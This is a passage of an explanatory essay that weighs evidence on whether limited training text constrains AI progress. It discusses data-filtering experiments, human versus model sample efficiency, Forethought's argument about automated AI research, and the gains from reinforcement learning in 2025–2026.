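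The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mainly tests what models learn from ordinary English web pages. "Better data" here partly means data that resembles the test. Millidge makes the same point about commercial models, saying that Llama 2 probably contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody measures this. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts.

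MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to a different cause. It found that most efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that, in the MIT team's comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM, an older design, trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An experiment at one small scale would miss most of such a gain.

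However, the MIT FutureTech team extrapolated its results from at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³, and it measured loss, which doesn't measure how much test scores improve with better data. The two experiments measure different things, and both were run at a far smaller scale than current models. Epoch AI's review concludes that better data and growing scale both matter, and that it isn't clear whether the numbers are consistent with either explanation.

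If data did drive much of the progress, a fixed supply of text would not have prevented it. Most of the datasets in Patel's experiment are different selections from the same source, Common Crawl, so the gains came largely from choosing pages better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has pointed out that AI systems could automate this work, since they can build a dataset, train a small model on it and measure the result. That could make data progress much faster for a while, but it could also use up the available gains sooner, because filtering can only select from pages that already exist.

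### Why do people need so much less text?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known warning about the supply of text at a conference in December 2024. He predicted that pretraining in its current form would end because "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He still expected AI to progress. He suggested that models could generate new data or compare several answers before replying, and he forecast superintelligent machines.

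In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gave a deeper reason for concern, which is that models generalize much worse than people. Sutskever compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student, who does well after 100 hours, will probably have the better career. People also learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can't have prepared them for either. Sutskever takes this as evidence that a better way of learning exists and that research, more than scale, will find it.

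Patel (2026) calculates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are 180,000 times as many.

Larger models can't close this gap under the standard scaling law. If a developer starts with a compute-optimal model and makes it infinitely large, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can roughly double without raising the loss. Patel estimates that this would cut the text needed by a factor of about 10. With the refitted exponents, the factor is about 7. The same limit caps the gains from undertraining. It applies to models trained in the usual way, so it is weak evidence about what a different training method could achieve.

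*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap between people and neural networks comes from unfair comparisons. A new driver has had many years to learn how objects move, while a neural network often starts with random parameters. The post cites an experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize ladders, enemies or keys. This raised the time players needed to finish from under two minutes to more than 20. The post also estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the largest disclosed text datasets contain.

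But people born blind, or both deaf and blind, have similar general intelligence with far less of this input. Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who commented on the post, both make this strong objection, which suggests that a child's extra sensory data can't explain most of the gap. Byrnes also points out that no existing algorithm can learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of varied experience.

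Evolution is another possible explanation. Patel argues that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to store the equivalent of a large model's parameters, which take up terabytes. The genome could still encode a good learning method or useful drives such as curiosity, but developers would have to discover those.

Known methods do seem to close some of the gap. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system described in the post, learns a model of the game and practices inside it. After about two hours of actual play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did very badly on some games that reward long exploration. The system gets more from each real example by doing much more computation, as ensembles and rewriting do for text. Nobody has shown that this works for the range of tasks that language models handle.

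Poor learning from small amounts of data need not make AI less useful. Patel notes that a company can train a model on an enormous amount of programming data once and then use it in billions of sessions, while every human programmer has to learn separately. This approach works for common tasks with many recorded examples, but much less well for unusual problems, new fields and jobs whose methods nobody has written down.

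### Could automated research get around the shortage?

Forethought argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it from speeding up. Its essay considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the programs and training methods behind their successors. Those successors then do better research and repeat the cycle, all without much new hardware. The essay examines four ways data might limit this process.

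One argument that a shortage would slow progress is that past progress relied on ever larger datasets, which can't keep growing. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same results from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. This answers the concern about quantity. But if much of the measured software progress came from choosing better human text, forecasts may be extending a trend that has a limit. Forethought accepts this problem and treats it as a separate bottleneck.

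**Human experts can't supply data better than their own work.** Developers have improved data by filtering out bad text and paying skilled people for demonstrations. To surpass the best people, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. Forethought replies that they could do so by thinking for longer and checking their work, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Each step might take 50% longer than it otherwise would, but still less time than the step before.

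That conclusion holds only if the handicap stays about the same at every step. The table shows an invented example in which, without the handicap, each step would take two-thirds as long as the one before. In the right-hand column, the handicap grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step.

| Step | No data problem | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
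| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

If the handicap grows, progress doesn't speed up at all. Forethought assumes the handicap stays constant, and there is no direct evidence about which assumption is more realistic. Good examples might get harder to make as AI moves further beyond what people know, or AI systems might get better at making them as fast as the difficulty increases.

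**A newly invented technique would have little text written about it.** Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invents a replacement, it has only its own few write-ups to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax" and expects companies to eliminate it by generating many worked examples and improving how models learn. Generated examples are more promising here than for ordinary prose because a system can run the code and measure whether a technique works. However, in the experiments on general text, synthetic data usually worked best when mixed with human writing, and there would be no human writing about a brand-new technique.

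Forethought argues that AI could learn each job without millions of examples, because automated researchers would first invent a method that learns from as little data as people do. That method would then carry over to other work, much as the Transformer, designed for text, also worked for images and sound. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would provide over 300 years of experience per job.

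This last answer nearly assumes what it needs to prove, because it responds to the objection that AI systems learn too slowly from small amounts of data by saying that AI systems will fix this. It isn't strictly circular, since AI research happens on computers, where a system can run experiments and see the results. A system could therefore become good at research through huge amounts of practice while still learning inefficiently. People learn more efficiently, so we also know that improvement is possible. But neither point shows that a system with this weakness could find the solution quickly. Forethought lists several promising routes, including better synthetic data and better learning from long prompts, but says it is unclear how much more efficient language model training has become in this respect.

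The essay's overall conclusion also depends on conditions it acknowledges. Data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few records of good research judgment. If gains depend on scale, that could also prevent an explosion, because training compute would grow slowly during one. Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute, which makes sense for its question, but progress would slow either way.

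Access to data could cause another delay. Many companies refuse to let AI developers train on their internal records because those records give them an edge over competitors. Forethought expects that within about a year of an explosion, companies in competitive industries will agree in exchange for high payments or models that only they may use. This is plausible where rivals are quick to adopt AI, but less so for hospitals or governments, which face less competition and hold more private data.

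Forethought makes a reasonable case that a shortage of text need not be permanent. Its estimate that data problems would at most double the length of an explosion is a judgment with little direct evidence behind it.

### Why did models keep improving in 2026?

Models continued to improve quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new one was above that trend.

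Much of AI progress since late 2024 came from reinforcement learning, most clearly in OpenAI's early reasoning models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its 2025 model o3 as on its predecessor, o1. The pretrained models they were built on probably differed much less, so Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

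In May 2025, Redwood Research noted that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest pretraining runs it knew of, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Many reports attributed this to a lack of good text. But weak gains don't prove a shortage, because the scaling law predicts shrinking gains even with unlimited text. With the refitted exponents, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5 may also have had too little reinforcement learning to show what its pretraining had achieved.

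The record of 2026 therefore can't show that text was plentiful, because a developer short of good text would put more money into reinforcement learning, and its models could keep improving at the same pace. Forethought believes that limited text slowed progress in 2025 compared with a world that had a larger internet, but that new techniques made up for it. This claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody can observe that other world.

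Kaplan's figure for compute and the sharp fall in OpenAI models' loss on code are both evidence that developers had not run out of text.

Reinforcement learning has its own data shortage. A model needs tasks that can be scored reliably, and it must sometimes succeed at them in order to learn. Redwood Research reported in 2025 that a lack of suitable tasks was limiting this kind of training. Patel describes companies hiring hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and scoring guides, and models then attempting each task hundreds or thousands of times. This work costs billions of dollars a year, and the results don't always carry over to other skills.

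Benchmark scores may hide that last problem. Sutskever suspects that developers design training tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to pass, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in everyday use. If so, scores will rise fastest where developers can easily make more training tasks, and an index built from those scores will reveal less about skills that models still have to learn from human writing.
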